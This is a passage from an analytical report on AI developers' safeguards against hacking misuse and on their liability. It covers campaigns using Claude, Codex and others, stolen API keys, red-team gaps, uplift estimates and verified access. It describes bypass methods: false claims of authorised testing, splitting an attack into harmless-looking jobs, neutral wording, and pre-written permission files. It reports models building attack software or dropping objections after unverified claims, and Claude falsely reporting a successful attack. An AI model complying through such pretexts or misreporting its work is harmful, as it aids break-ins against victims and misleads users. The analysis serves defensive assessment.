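An assessor should ask who could have used a bypass as well as who did. Anthropic could fairly argue that nobody should expect a safeguard to stop a government's hackers if the bypass had required a government's resources. Here, the software for splitting up the work took some engineering, but anyone could have typed the cover story. That makes the failure to stop it harder to excuse than the attackers' government ties suggest.

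### Fourteen companies and an amateur

*Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) describes a June 2026 case in which an amateur used Claude and Codex to compromise the companies. The developers cannot defend their safeguards by pointing to the attacker's skill, because safeguards against hacking exist largely to stop people like this, who want to break in but lack the training.

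Two developers' protections failed in the same case, so an assessor needs a timeline for each, and also needs to know how the hacker divided the work between the two agents. If the hacker used one agent on seven of the companies and the other on the remaining seven, each developer had seven complete attacks in its logs and should have recognised at least some of them. If one agent looked for flaws in all 14 companies and the other wrote the code to exploit them, each developer had only half of each attack in its logs, and any of those halves might have passed for honest work. The same 14 break-ins would be much stronger evidence of poor monitoring in the first situation.

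### Stolen keys and work that never stopped

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers hacking operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, all of which used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. In several, the attackers used other people's accounts.

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. Suspected affiliates stole AI keys during their break-ins and used them to run further attacks. They used one key for about three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity company and kept attacking a nonprofit they had already breached. Three weeks is a long time for attackers this fast. In one intrusion, they went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, they collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, covering over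 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

A lone French-speaking activist lasted longer, using only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist's software rotated among the keys and mixed its requests with those of the legitimate owners. Monitoring each customer separately might have shown slightly odd behaviour at several companies but no obvious attacker. The activist broke into at least a third of the 42 organisations Anthropic tracked as targets.

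Other attackers had their own accounts. A Chinese-speaking team, including two undergraduates, had Claude search security products for unknown flaws around the clock, often unattended. One of the team's workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The volume of work might have exposed the team, but its content resembled what security companies do legitimately. One of the students had interned at such a company, so even a check of professional background might have supported an application for access.

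| Case | How the attackers got Claude's help | Known duration | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign, 2025 | False claim of security testing, attack split into small jobs | Ten-day investigation, unknown delay before it | Closed accounts, warned affected organisations, improved classifiers |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Partly through customers' stolen keys | About three weeks on one key | Closed accounts, added detection, worked with victims and authorities |
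| Activist against political groups | Customers' stolen keys, in rotation | One month | Disrupted the campaign and strengthened safeguards |
| Chinese-speaking flaw hunters | Own accounts, with no clear account of the pretext | At least a month | Closed accounts and added monitoring |
| Thief who turned to AI companies | Keys stolen from an AI vendor | About four days for attacks on some 30 companies | Disrupted the campaign and strengthened safeguards |

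Anthropic credits its own investigators with identifying all five. But outsiders sometimes notice first. The same September report describes a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that Anthropic found after a tip from researchers following the Wagner mercenary group.

Anthropic's restriction on access to an unreleased Claude model did hold. The thief in the last row tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, and all of them failed. Keys stolen from customers gave access to products those customers could already use, but not to the unreleased model.

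The September case studies describe what the attackers did with Claude in much more detail than how they got it to help, so some of the cases are hard to classify. When a model writes part of an attack, the attacker may have bypassed the safeguards, or the request may have fallen outside what the developer meant to block.

Developers also aim to block different things on different models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable and Mythos, its most heavily guarded models, so the hacking in the report got past the lighter protection on the others. Lighter protection is reasonable on a less capable model, because the model adds less danger and safeguards still inconvenience honest users. But these models were capable enough for one person to break into political organisations and for a small group to reach dozens of companies in a day and a half. Anthropic still has to explain why it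 thought the lighter safeguards were sufficient for these models, and it can't do that by pointing to the clean record of Fable and Mythos.

### Older models, simple software

*Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) summarises an October report by the security company CrowdStrike on four hacking groups. Each group used a harness, the software that connects a model to outside tools so that it can act as an agent. Two groups had sophisticated harnesses and two had simple ones, but the groups with simple harnesses still broke into numerous organisations. CrowdStrike concluded that the main limit on such campaigns is the attackers' token budget (how much model use they can pay for) rather than difficult engineering.

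If that's right, stolen keys disguise attackers and also let them use the model without paying. A developer that limits sudden increases in spending on a customer's key, or asks the customer about a jump in usage, would then be protecting against large campaigns as well as fraud on the customer.

Most of the four groups used older models and presented their work as authorised testing. Developers tend to announce their strongest safeguards with their newest models, so testing the newest one reveals little about how well the models these groups chose were protected. An older model still on sale also has a longer public history of bypasses. Once those bypasses are widely known, keeping the model available unchanged comes close to leaving a known weakness unrepaired. Withdrawing it would disrupt customers who have built products on it, but the developer could add newer filters without changing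 the model itself.

Knowing which model attackers used doesn't always tell an assessor which safeguards were in place. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes attacks on several valuable targets in which spies used DeepSeek and another commercial model. DeepSeek releases open-weight models, so an assessor has to know whether the spies used its hosted service or ran their own copy. Without that information, the assessor can't tell whether DeepSeek's monitoring failed or never had a chance to work.

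Security companies often begin investigating an attack by examining the attackers' servers. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) traces the theft of data from financial institutions through the attackers' infrastructure. Such evidence can show that a theft happened and which tools the thieves had, but not when an AI developer's monitor first raised an alarm. Judging the developer's response therefore still requires the developer's cooperation.

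The CyberCartel campaign had 400 or more financial targets in Latin America, but target counts can be misleading. A target may be an organisation that the attackers broke into, one they scanned, or just a name on a list. The spying campaign had about 30 targets and only a handful of confirmed victims. CyberCartel would have had about eight victims if the attackers broke into one target in 50, and about 100 if they broke into one in four. Even with an exact victim count, an investigator couldn't tell which safeguard failed without knowing what the attackers asked a model to do and how it responded.

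### What the attackers typed

Cisco Talos has collected direct evidence of such requests, including prompt histories from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Cursor, a coding program that can use several companies' models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers accidentally exposed the material online.

Cisco Talos found that users mostly just said the work was allowed, and it found no elaborate codes or other sophisticated tricks. Some claimed to own the computers they were attacking, and others described the job as a hacking contest or a bug bounty. Some split risky work across several sessions, or wrote permission in advance into files the agent read each time it started. One group built a platform around neutral wording, so that its agents carried out harmless-sounding requests without being shown the attack as a whole.

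One user wanted software for denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. The user said it was for testing protections on a home network. After some questions about the target, the model built the software. As later requests made this story less and less plausible, the model repeatedly and correctly objected, but by then the user had working software and apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send the traffic. The separate graders in *BLINDSPOT* are meant to catch refusals that come too late, as these did.

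In a second case, refusal training led the model to raise the right objection, but one unverified claim from the user was enough to overcome it. The user planned to email a fake account update to huge lists of old addresses to see which still worked. The model pointed out that many of the recipients had never signed up and called the plan close to phishing. When the user replied that they were all former members of his website, the model accepted this without evidence and withdrew its ethical objection. It even suggested an innocent explanation for the names of the data files, which pointed to other companies' customers.

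Coding agents normally ask the user before they run a command. The logs show that one French-speaking hacker had approved 121 types of command in advance, and that the criminal in CloudSEK's case had switched off these prompts entirely. The prompts mainly protect users from an agent's mistakes. A criminal who turns them off hasn't bypassed a safeguard meant to protect victims, so these cases should be counted separately from failed refusals and missed alarms.

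Talos concludes that guardrails gave little protection across models and platforms. The evidence is strong that simply claiming to have permission can work, since researchers read the attackers' words. The evidence is weaker on how often it works, because careless people are over-represented in the sample and a hacker who gave up after three refusals would leave a short log that might not attract much attention. Getting help also didn't guarantee a successful attack. Talos found that unskilled users ended up with software that did little and was hard for them to maintain, while skilled users built very effective platforms.

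### The 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed a larger sample of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage.

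Most people wanted help preparing for an attack. About two thirds of the accounts used Claude to write malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between computers inside a network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The number of different techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with the rest of its risk (r = 0.27), and so was technical skill (r = 0.28).

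The 2025 spying campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, though it used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts. It was dangerous because it chained those techniques together with little human involvement. A monitor that counts suspicious requests would have ranked it alongside much less serious misuse. A monitor that tracks the order of an agent's actions, from scanning to breaking in to copying data, would have had a better chance of identifying the campaign as more serious.

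The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this mainly as a change in what attackers do, though they allow that better detection may have contributed. The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts rose from about 0.50 to 1.28. Better detection alone could have produced this rise if Anthropic had become about 2.5 times better at catching higher-risk accounts and no better at catching low-risk ones. An improvement that large and one-sided may be unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the increase. The researchers also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, which could have shifted the mix.

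A more basic limit of the study is that it describes what people used Claude for but not how long each account stayed active after the first clear sign of misuse, which an assessor of safeguards also needs to know. If one company banned the same 832 accounts within an hour and another took a month, a study of techniques would make the two companies look much alike.

### How well red-teaming matches these attacks

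Red-teamers mostly look for bypasses that take a lot of work to find. The UK institute's experts needed six hours to break GPT-5.5, whereas the attackers in the Talos logs often got past a model's safeguards with one sentence. This difference has several possible causes, not all of which reflect badly on the tests.

Many of the attackers used older or more lightly guarded products than the ones red-teamers tested. Others asked for dual-use help that the developer had never meant to block. An attacker who falsely claims permission to scan a server, for example, has bypassed little if the model would have scanned it anyway. But some of the mismatch between red-team results and real cases comes from a gap in the tests. The number of hours it takes to find a universal jailbreak measures how well safeguards resist a determined expert, but not how often they fail against someone with an ordinary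 account and a mundane false cover story. Many of the attackers in the real cases fit that second description.

Some research has tested methods close to those used in these attacks. Linder and colleagues found that changing one opening line turned refusals into compliance, almost exactly as Talos saw in the logs. Clymer and colleagues let red-teamers split requests, as the spies did. But jailbreak tests don't show how well safeguards handle stolen keys. To test that, red-teamers have to try to steal keys, use them in unusual ways and measure how long the developer takes to notice.

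A more realistic test of false permission would start with complete jobs from real cases. Testers would add an ordinary lie to each one, run it from an account that the developer can ban, and record how far the agent got before something stopped it. Say the model refuses 60 out of 100 such jobs. Monitoring detects 30 of the other 40, but in 20 of those the agent has already copied the victim's data. The developer could truthfully report that it refused or detected 90% of the attacks, even though it prevented only 70% of the thefts.

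The testers should also run the same jobs, in the same words, for people who have permission, like the student defenders Campbell and colleagues studied. Any large difference between the two groups' results would have to come from identity checks, proof of permission or the account's history, so the test would also show whether those safeguards had any effect.

### Judging what the developer did next

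Work on responding to failures after release began before most of these attacks were possible. In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed a framework that borrowed from how companies handle ordinary cyber incidents. They wanted developers to prepare for failures, monitor released models, act when something went wrong, and follow up afterwards. Developers could restrict particular users, limit how much people used a model or what they used it for, or withdraw the model altogether. They also advised developers to make sure their customer contracts allowed these steps, to avoid disputes during an emergency.

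The 2023 framework was written for catastrophic dangers and leaves out open-weight models, but it has held up well for hosted ones. Nearly all of the developers' responses to the hacking cases, such as account bans and better detection, fall at the mild end of its range. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 was at the severe end, though it took a government order. The recent cases also give a sense of how fast a response has to be, which the framework couldn't provide in 2023.

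**Speed.** A developer should be able to give separate times for the first harmful request, the first sign that a reasonable reviewer would have acted on, the review, and the moment the attacker lost access. A single figure such as "ten days" doesn't show whether the alarm came late or the developer reacted to it slowly. The deadline for responding should depend on how fast the attack is. If each break-in takes three hours, a criminal who attacks one victim at a time could finish three before a developer that takes ten hours to respond, or 168 if their key works for three weeks. Real criminals won't reach these numbers, because many targets resist, but agents can also attack several targets at once.

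Closing accounts is useful only if the developer finds most of an operation's accounts and the attackers can't easily open more. Organised groups can open a great many. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic found more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts used in one effort to copy its models' outputs, and linked them to Alibaba. That wasn't hacking, but a criminal group could use the same approach on a smaller scale. The number of accounts closed is therefore a poor measure of success, and a better one would be how long the same group stays away.

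When a thief uses a customer's stolen key, the developer should cancel the key rather than ban the customer. Banning a payroll firm, for example, would punish a victim and might stop people's wages from going out. The developer should tell the firm about the theft and help it find out what the thief did in its name. The firm also needs to know how the key leaked, since otherwise the thief may steal the replacement.

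Outsiders can't judge a company's bare claim that it has strengthened its safeguards. After the spying campaign, Anthropic named the types of improvement it was making, which is a start. Guru and colleagues are more specific, listing new signals for spotting agents that carry out many steps or choose their next target without human direction, and real-time blocking of ransomware development and mass data theft on the most capable models. The developer should test its fixes by replaying the original attack on the repaired system, with a different cover story and different targets, and publish how far the attack gets. It should do this on every model it still sells, because a fix that covers only the newest one leaves the older models available to groups like most of the four CrowdStrike described.

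A developer may learn about a break-in before the victim does, because the victim's name is in the attacker's prompts. An early warning gives the victim time to change passwords and shut the intruder out. But an agent may falsely report a successful attack, as Claude did to the spies using it, and a company that receives a mistaken warning could waste a weekend investigating its systems. Still, a theft can take only three hours, so the developer shouldn't wait for proof. It can send what it has immediately and say that it hasn't confirmed the break-in.

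It's also unclear who should warn indirect victims, such as the customers of a hacked company. ShinyHunters affiliates went through one software company to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic says it worked with victims, and it would be natural for the software company to contact its customers. An assessor should still check that somebody warned them, because each company can easily assume the other has.

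The same kind of attack kept recurring. After the spying campaign, an attacker used Claude in a breach of Mexican government systems. VentureBeat (2026) reports that Anthropic banned the accounts and said its latest model was better at detecting misuse, but by then the records of 195 million taxpayers had been taken. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that the spies' methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. In October, most of CrowdStrike's four groups were still claiming to be doing authorised testing, the same pretext the spies had used a year earlier.

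This doesn't prove that Anthropic's fixes failed, though it looks bad. Some later attackers used other companies' models, and a developer that gets better at detection will have more cases to report. The fairest test is whether the same bypass still works on the same model after the repair. If an attacker gets an agent to carry out a whole attack in September by falsely claiming to be testing security, and a slightly reworded claim works again in December, the developer can no longer say that the pretext was unexpected.

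## Whether better safeguards would have prevented the harm

A developer whose safeguards plainly failed can still argue that the crime would have happened anyway. The thief might have written the exploit himself, used a competitor's model, or downloaded one that nobody monitors. To test that argument, an investigator has to estimate what the thief would have done if the model had refused, because logs don't record what would have happened. Courts have their own rules on causation, but they need the same estimate.

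### What the model added

In the web-shop case, the investigator would start with the thief's chance of breaking in by himself, using free scanners and online guides. Next come his chances with an open-weight model and with another hosted model, allowing for the time he would need to get past its safeguards. The investigator also has to guess which of these he would have chosen, since a refused attacker won't always find the best alternative. With invented figures:

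| What the attacker uses | Chance that the break-in succeeds | Share of refused attackers who would turn to it |
|---|---|---|
| Own skills and ordinary tools | 2% | 30% |
| An open-weight model | 10% | 50% |
| Another hosted model | 14% | 20% |
| The model in question | 20% | – |

After a refusal, the average chance of success would be

0.3 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% + 0.2 × 14% = 8.4%

The model therefore added 11.6 percentage points. Using the same success rates, a critic who compared the model with no AI at all would get 18 points, and a developer that assumed every thief would find the best substitute would get 6.

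Suppose a break-in succeeded. If everyone who would have succeeded by another route would also have succeeded with this model, there is a 58% chance (11.6 ÷ 20) that a refusal would have prevented it. But better safeguards wouldn't have refused every time. If they would have stopped 60% of such attackers, the chance that they would have prevented this break-in is about 35%.

An early refusal also prevents more harm than a late ban. If the model refuses a thief's first request, he gets nothing from it. If the developer bans him only after the model has mapped the shop's network, he can give the map to another model and carry on.

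### Speed, scale and depth

In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic describes uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI" and looks for it in an attack's speed, scale and depth. Which of these changed most varies among the report's cases.

A Russian spying group gained mainly speed. It had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware, then rebuild the malware until they no longer did. Spies have long done this by hand, but slowly, and defenders relied on that delay. The thief who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days gained scale by repeating one successful method with small changes. Anthropic doesn't define depth, but it seems to cover how sophisticated the work is and how far it reaches into a target. For example, the activist who attacked European political groups worked alone to build a search engine over tens of millions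 of stolen and leaked records. Anyone could use it to look up, by name, people linked to a political movement.

When a model increases the scale of a harm, safeguards could have prevented part of it. Suppose a thief breaks into 14 shops in a week with a model's help and could have managed only two without it. If the model had refused, 12 of the shops would have been spared, but nobody can say which 12. If he picked his targets at random, each shop would have had a six in seven chance of escaping.

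Anthropic also notes that none of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new technique, so skilled people could already do everything the model did. That is a poor defence for a developer when the attacker was one person without those skills, or when the model made it easy to attack victims who had previously not been worth the effort.

Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's estimates. Anthropic judges that several of the campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but it doesn't estimate how many, and nobody has watched the same attackers work without AI. Its definition also compares using Claude with using no AI, which corresponds to the critic's 18 points in the example. Anthropic has a reason to prefer a high estimate, which advertises the model's power, and a reason to prefer a low one, which reduces the company's share of the blame.

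Comparing how often an attacker succeeded before and after losing access would give better evidence. If a gang broke into ten companies a month with Claude and eight a month after Anthropic banned the gang, the ban achieved little. Anthropic has only the figure from before the ban, so police or victims would have to supply the later one.

### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can measure uplift directly by giving some people a model and others none. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people with little laboratory experience. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind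 and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI moderately reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it.

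The models may still have helped. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people did that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also got further, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The result is of little use for judging hacking risk. Many of the novices' difficulties were physical, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A hacker's AI agent can type the commands itself, and a failed exploit often returns an error within seconds, whereas a failed cell culture can set the work back by days. The trial also used models from mid-2025, well before GPT-5.6 Sol completed the UK institute's simulated network attack in most of its attempts, with no novice involved.

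The comparison group is the bigger problem for judging one developer. That group had no AI, while people in the other group could switch freely among three companies' models, so the trial estimates what AI in general added and can't isolate any one model's contribution.

A hacking trial could fix this by having four groups of novices attack simulated company networks. The first group would have ordinary tools, the second an open-weight model, the third the hosted model with its safeguards, and the fourth the same hosted model without them. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much the safeguarded model adds to what anyone can download. Comparing the third and fourth would show how much the safeguards reduce the model's help to novices.

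### If attackers simply go elsewhere

Many people in the industry expect that attackers refused by one AI model will soon find a substitute. In its plan for cyber defence, OpenAI wrote that advanced hacking ability was unlikely to stay with a few leading American companies for long.

Measurements partly support this. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier hosted models. GLM-5.2 matched the best hosted models released four months before it on short hacking tasks, and one released almost seven months before it on longer simulated attacks. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. Cost was no obstacle either, because a long simulated attack that cost about $85 with Claude Opus cost an estimated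 $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek. The gap keeps changing, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2.

Even when attackers will eventually get an ability from another model, a delay of several months is valuable if defenders use it. Suppose a hosted model can exploit a flaw in a web shop's site in January and an open-weight model can do so in June. If the hosted model refuses to help a thief in January and the shop repairs the flaw in March, the thief can't exploit it when the open-weight model arrives.

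The substitute may also be worse at completing a long attack. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of AISI's 32-step attack, then stalled. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* finds that the strongest hosted models are still clearly better at sustaining a long operation and recovering from setbacks. A thief who switches models may get into a network but fail to reach the customer database. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so both kinds of model would probably do worse against a real company.

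Attackers' behaviour suggests that they don't see all models as equal. Anthropic describes a trade in stolen Claude access, and fraudsters who advertised cheap Claude while secretly sending customers' requests to a different model. The thief who attacked AI companies was after an unreleased Claude model. People don't go to such trouble for something they can easily replace. Still, stolen keys would attract thieves even if the model were ordinary, because somebody else pays for the use and gets the blame.

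Switching to another model takes time, but how much varies greatly. A gang whose software can connect to any model may only need to change a setting, and the criminal whose files CloudSEK found was already running four different agents. An amateur with one subscription has more to learn. Safeguards are therefore likely to divert professionals to other models and to stop some amateurs.

A refusal can also reduce the harm when the user keeps using the model. Anthropic reports that in the Central African propaganda operation, Claude refused to name real people as militants in material meant to provoke security forces to act against them. The operator turned to stories based on anonymous sources. The propaganda continued, but the refused request would have put identifiable people in danger.

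The other problem with the substitution argument is that every developer can make it by pointing to the others, as OpenAI does in its clause on less careful rivals. Anthropic's draft scale for rating bypasses has the same weakness, because it counts other companies' public models among the tools attackers already have. If three companies' models could all write the same exploit, a bypass of any one of them would rate zero.

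A fairer comparison assumes that the other developers of hosted models also took reasonable care. In the invented example, the 20% who would have gone to another hosted model would then be refused there too. If they fell back on an open-weight model, the average chance of success after a refusal would drop from 8.4% to 7.6%. The change is small because most of the substitution in this example comes from open-weight models. A developer of a hosted model can't control whether those are available, so it has a better argument when it points to them than when it points to careless competitors.

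The weight the argument deserves also depends on the kind of help. Anthropic reasons that when many models can already find a particular flaw, letting Fable find it too allows defenders to repair it. This makes sense for finding flaws, because defenders benefit at least as much as attackers, but not for ransomware, which Anthropic aims to block no matter what other models will do.

### The missing Fable and Mythos cases

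Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was a case of distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs. One possible explanation for their absence from the other cases is their safeguards, which Anthropic says greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful hacking tasks.

Chance could also explain why none of the six hacking groups used Fable 5. The hacking section covers nine months, and Fable 5 was on general sale for about two of them. Suppose a third of hackers would have chosen it while it was available. Each group would then have had about a 7.4% chance of using it, and the chance that none of the six did would be 63%, even if its safeguards had no effect.

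But Anthropic's statement that it found no malicious hacking on these models covers more than the published cases. Anthropic banned 832 accounts in the year to March 2026, or about 70 a month. If that pace continued over the summer and a third of hackers would have preferred Fable, it should have found dozens of cases. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the broader statement, even though it is a good one for the published cases.

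Users needed approval to use Mythos, and this restriction probably accounts for much of its clean record. It can't explain Fable's clean record, because Fable was open to the public. The distillation case shows that at least one determined abuser gained access to one of these models.

Price may have deterred some amateurs. According to Anthropic, by October subscribers to its basic paid plan had to buy extra credits to use the newest Fable and Mythos models. But several of the groups used stolen keys, so the price wouldn't have deterred them.

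Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. A bypass that gets past the filters might also get past the monitors. Anthropic also exempts some organisations with Fable or Mythos access from the data retention that monitoring relies on, so a thief using one of those organisations' keys would leave much less evidence.

Stronger safeguards are probably a large part of the explanation, given how well Fable 5 did in FAR.AI's tests. But the same attackers could use Anthropic's Opus or Sonnet instead, so Fable's safeguards only had to be more trouble to get around than switching models. To the extent that attackers switched, the safeguards moved the harm to another Anthropic product, and a developer can't use the availability of a substitute as an excuse when it sells that substitute itself.

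Anthropic could test much of this with its own logs by checking whether each user banned for hacking with Opus had first tried Fable. Many blocked attempts followed by a switch would suggest that the safeguards led attackers to use Opus instead. If none had tried Fable, the price probably put them off or they never wanted it. Neither result would rule out misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

### What an open-weight developer can do

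The developer of an open-weight model has to do nearly all of its work to prevent misuse before release. The most direct option is to make the model worse at hacking. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the results.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model's hacking skill had grown as a side effect of training on general security material and tasks. Moonshot removed this material at two stages of training and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program.

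A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released version. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Training had raised the score by 57.2 points, and the filtering lowered it by 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain.

Filtering raises the share of exploit tasks the model fails from 9.5% to 19%. That would make little difference to an attacker with a choice of targets. If a company's systems contain three suitable flaws and the model's chances on each are independent, the filtered model exploits at least one of them 99.3% of the time and the unfiltered one 99.9%. Filtering matters more against an attacker who needs one particular exploit, because the filtered model is twice as likely to fail.

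Moonshot defends the release partly by comparing the model with proprietary ones. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says the model trails proprietary models that have been public for at least three months. This is the wrong comparison for misuse, because those models have filters and account bans. An unguarded model can be weaker than all of them and still be the most capable one available to an attacker they have blocked.

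The better comparison is with other open-weight models, and it gives Moonshot a stronger case. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the test, so attackers already had a free model that was slightly better than Kimi K3.1 Pro at writing exploits. But the test doesn't cover long operations across a network. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a strong agent, and if it is better than DeepSeek's model at such operations, it could still give attackers a capability they didn't have.

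Filtering is harder to undo than refusal training, which users can often reverse easily. To restore the missing knowledge, a user has to find suitable material and pay for further training. A determined group may manage this, so the developer should try it first and report how much skill the model regains and at what cost. Those results would be more useful than the untouched model's score.

Developers can also delay publishing a model's weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service first and planned to publish the weights within two weeks. A hosted period lets the developer see how people misuse the model while it can still decide to withhold the weights, but two weeks is short, since some criminal campaigns have run undetected for longer.

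Licences offer some control over companies that host the model for others. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's terms require larger hosting businesses to have a separate agreement with Moonshot. A developer could use such agreements to require monitoring and account bans. Criminals running private copies would ignore the licence, but those without their own servers would have fewer hosting services to use.

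### What strict safeguards cost defenders

Safeguards also stop people who are trying to prevent break-ins. A writer for AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, asked Claude Code to help analyse a worm that was attacking Claude Code users. Claude Code refused and referred the writer to Anthropic's verification programme. Anthropic classes malware analysis as benign for Fable 5, so it would consider blocking it a mistake, but the block would still delay a defender during an attack.

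Whether a stricter filter would do more good than harm depends on how many refused attackers would go elsewhere. Suppose it would refuse 100 more attackers like those in the invented example, along with 5,000 more defenders. Because some attackers would go elsewhere, it prevents 11.6 break-ins. If one in 400 of the refused defenders then leaves open a flaw that a criminal uses, the filter causes 12.5 break-ins and does more harm than good. Assuming that refused attackers would have no AI at all would raise the number of prevented break-ins to 18 and reverse the conclusion.

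A fair calculation also has to allow for defenders switching models. A hospital's security team can run GLM-5.2 as easily as a thief can, and may prefer to keep its data in-house. But it would then have a weaker model for the problems where it most needs a strong one.

Verified access tries to relax safeguards for defenders alone. In the same example, if it exempts 80% of the defenders, the strict filter causes only 2.5 break-ins. If 10 of the 100 attackers also get verified, through fraud or a stolen account, the filter still prevents about 10.4 break-ins, so verified access is clearly worthwhile on these numbers.

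OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* compares responses to the same requests at different levels of access. When a user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, ordinary GPT-5.5 blocks the request or suggests safer alternatives, while the version for verified users provides the exploit. When the user asks to run it against a live website, the verified version declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a small group of approved defenders, runs it. Nothing in that request shows that the website's owner agreed. OpenAI accepts that wider access will require more confidence about which systems people target and whether they have permission.

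Anthropic's own programme has a tier above the one for writing exploits, and this higher tier is normally limited to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic prohibits extortion and denial-of-service attacks even in this tier, and reviews every applicant for it together with the US government. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Members of the lowest tier have until 15 December to stop using API keys, which would close the route that many of the September attackers used.

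Anthropic aims to answer applications for verification within seven business days. A company that discovers an intruder and applies on a Monday might not hear back until Wednesday of the following week, but some of the thefts in Anthropic's cases took three hours. Verification therefore helps mainly those who apply before they need it. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still be refused for work their tier allows.

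A small web shop with no security staff is unlikely to apply for access, and will benefit only if a security company uses the model on its behalf. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI began letting approved security vendors build its verified access into their products. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose own staff use Claude to do security work for customers, but not yet for products that customers operate themselves. OpenAI's approach can reach more defenders, but it relies on each vendor to notice when a customer is a criminal.

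There is little public data on how well any of this works. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. To judge the compromise, outsiders would also need to know how many honest applicants the companies turn away, how long approval takes, and how many verified accounts are later used in attacks.

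## Reasonable care and liability for a criminal's use of a model

A hacker who steals a company's data is liable for the damage, but he is often abroad, unidentified or unable to pay, so his victims have a reason to sue the developer whose model he used. In the United States they would most likely sue for negligence, the civil wrong of harming someone through lack of reasonable care. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), considers negligence the only liability of this general kind that clearly applies to AI developers today. State judges have made most negligence law case by case. They have barely begun to apply it to crimes committed with general-purpose models, so for now lawyers have to reason from older cases about things like guns, anthrax and tugboats. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports one suit alleging that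 ChatGPT helped a woman plan her husband's murder.

### Duty, breach, causation and harm

A victim has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury is of a kind courts compensate.

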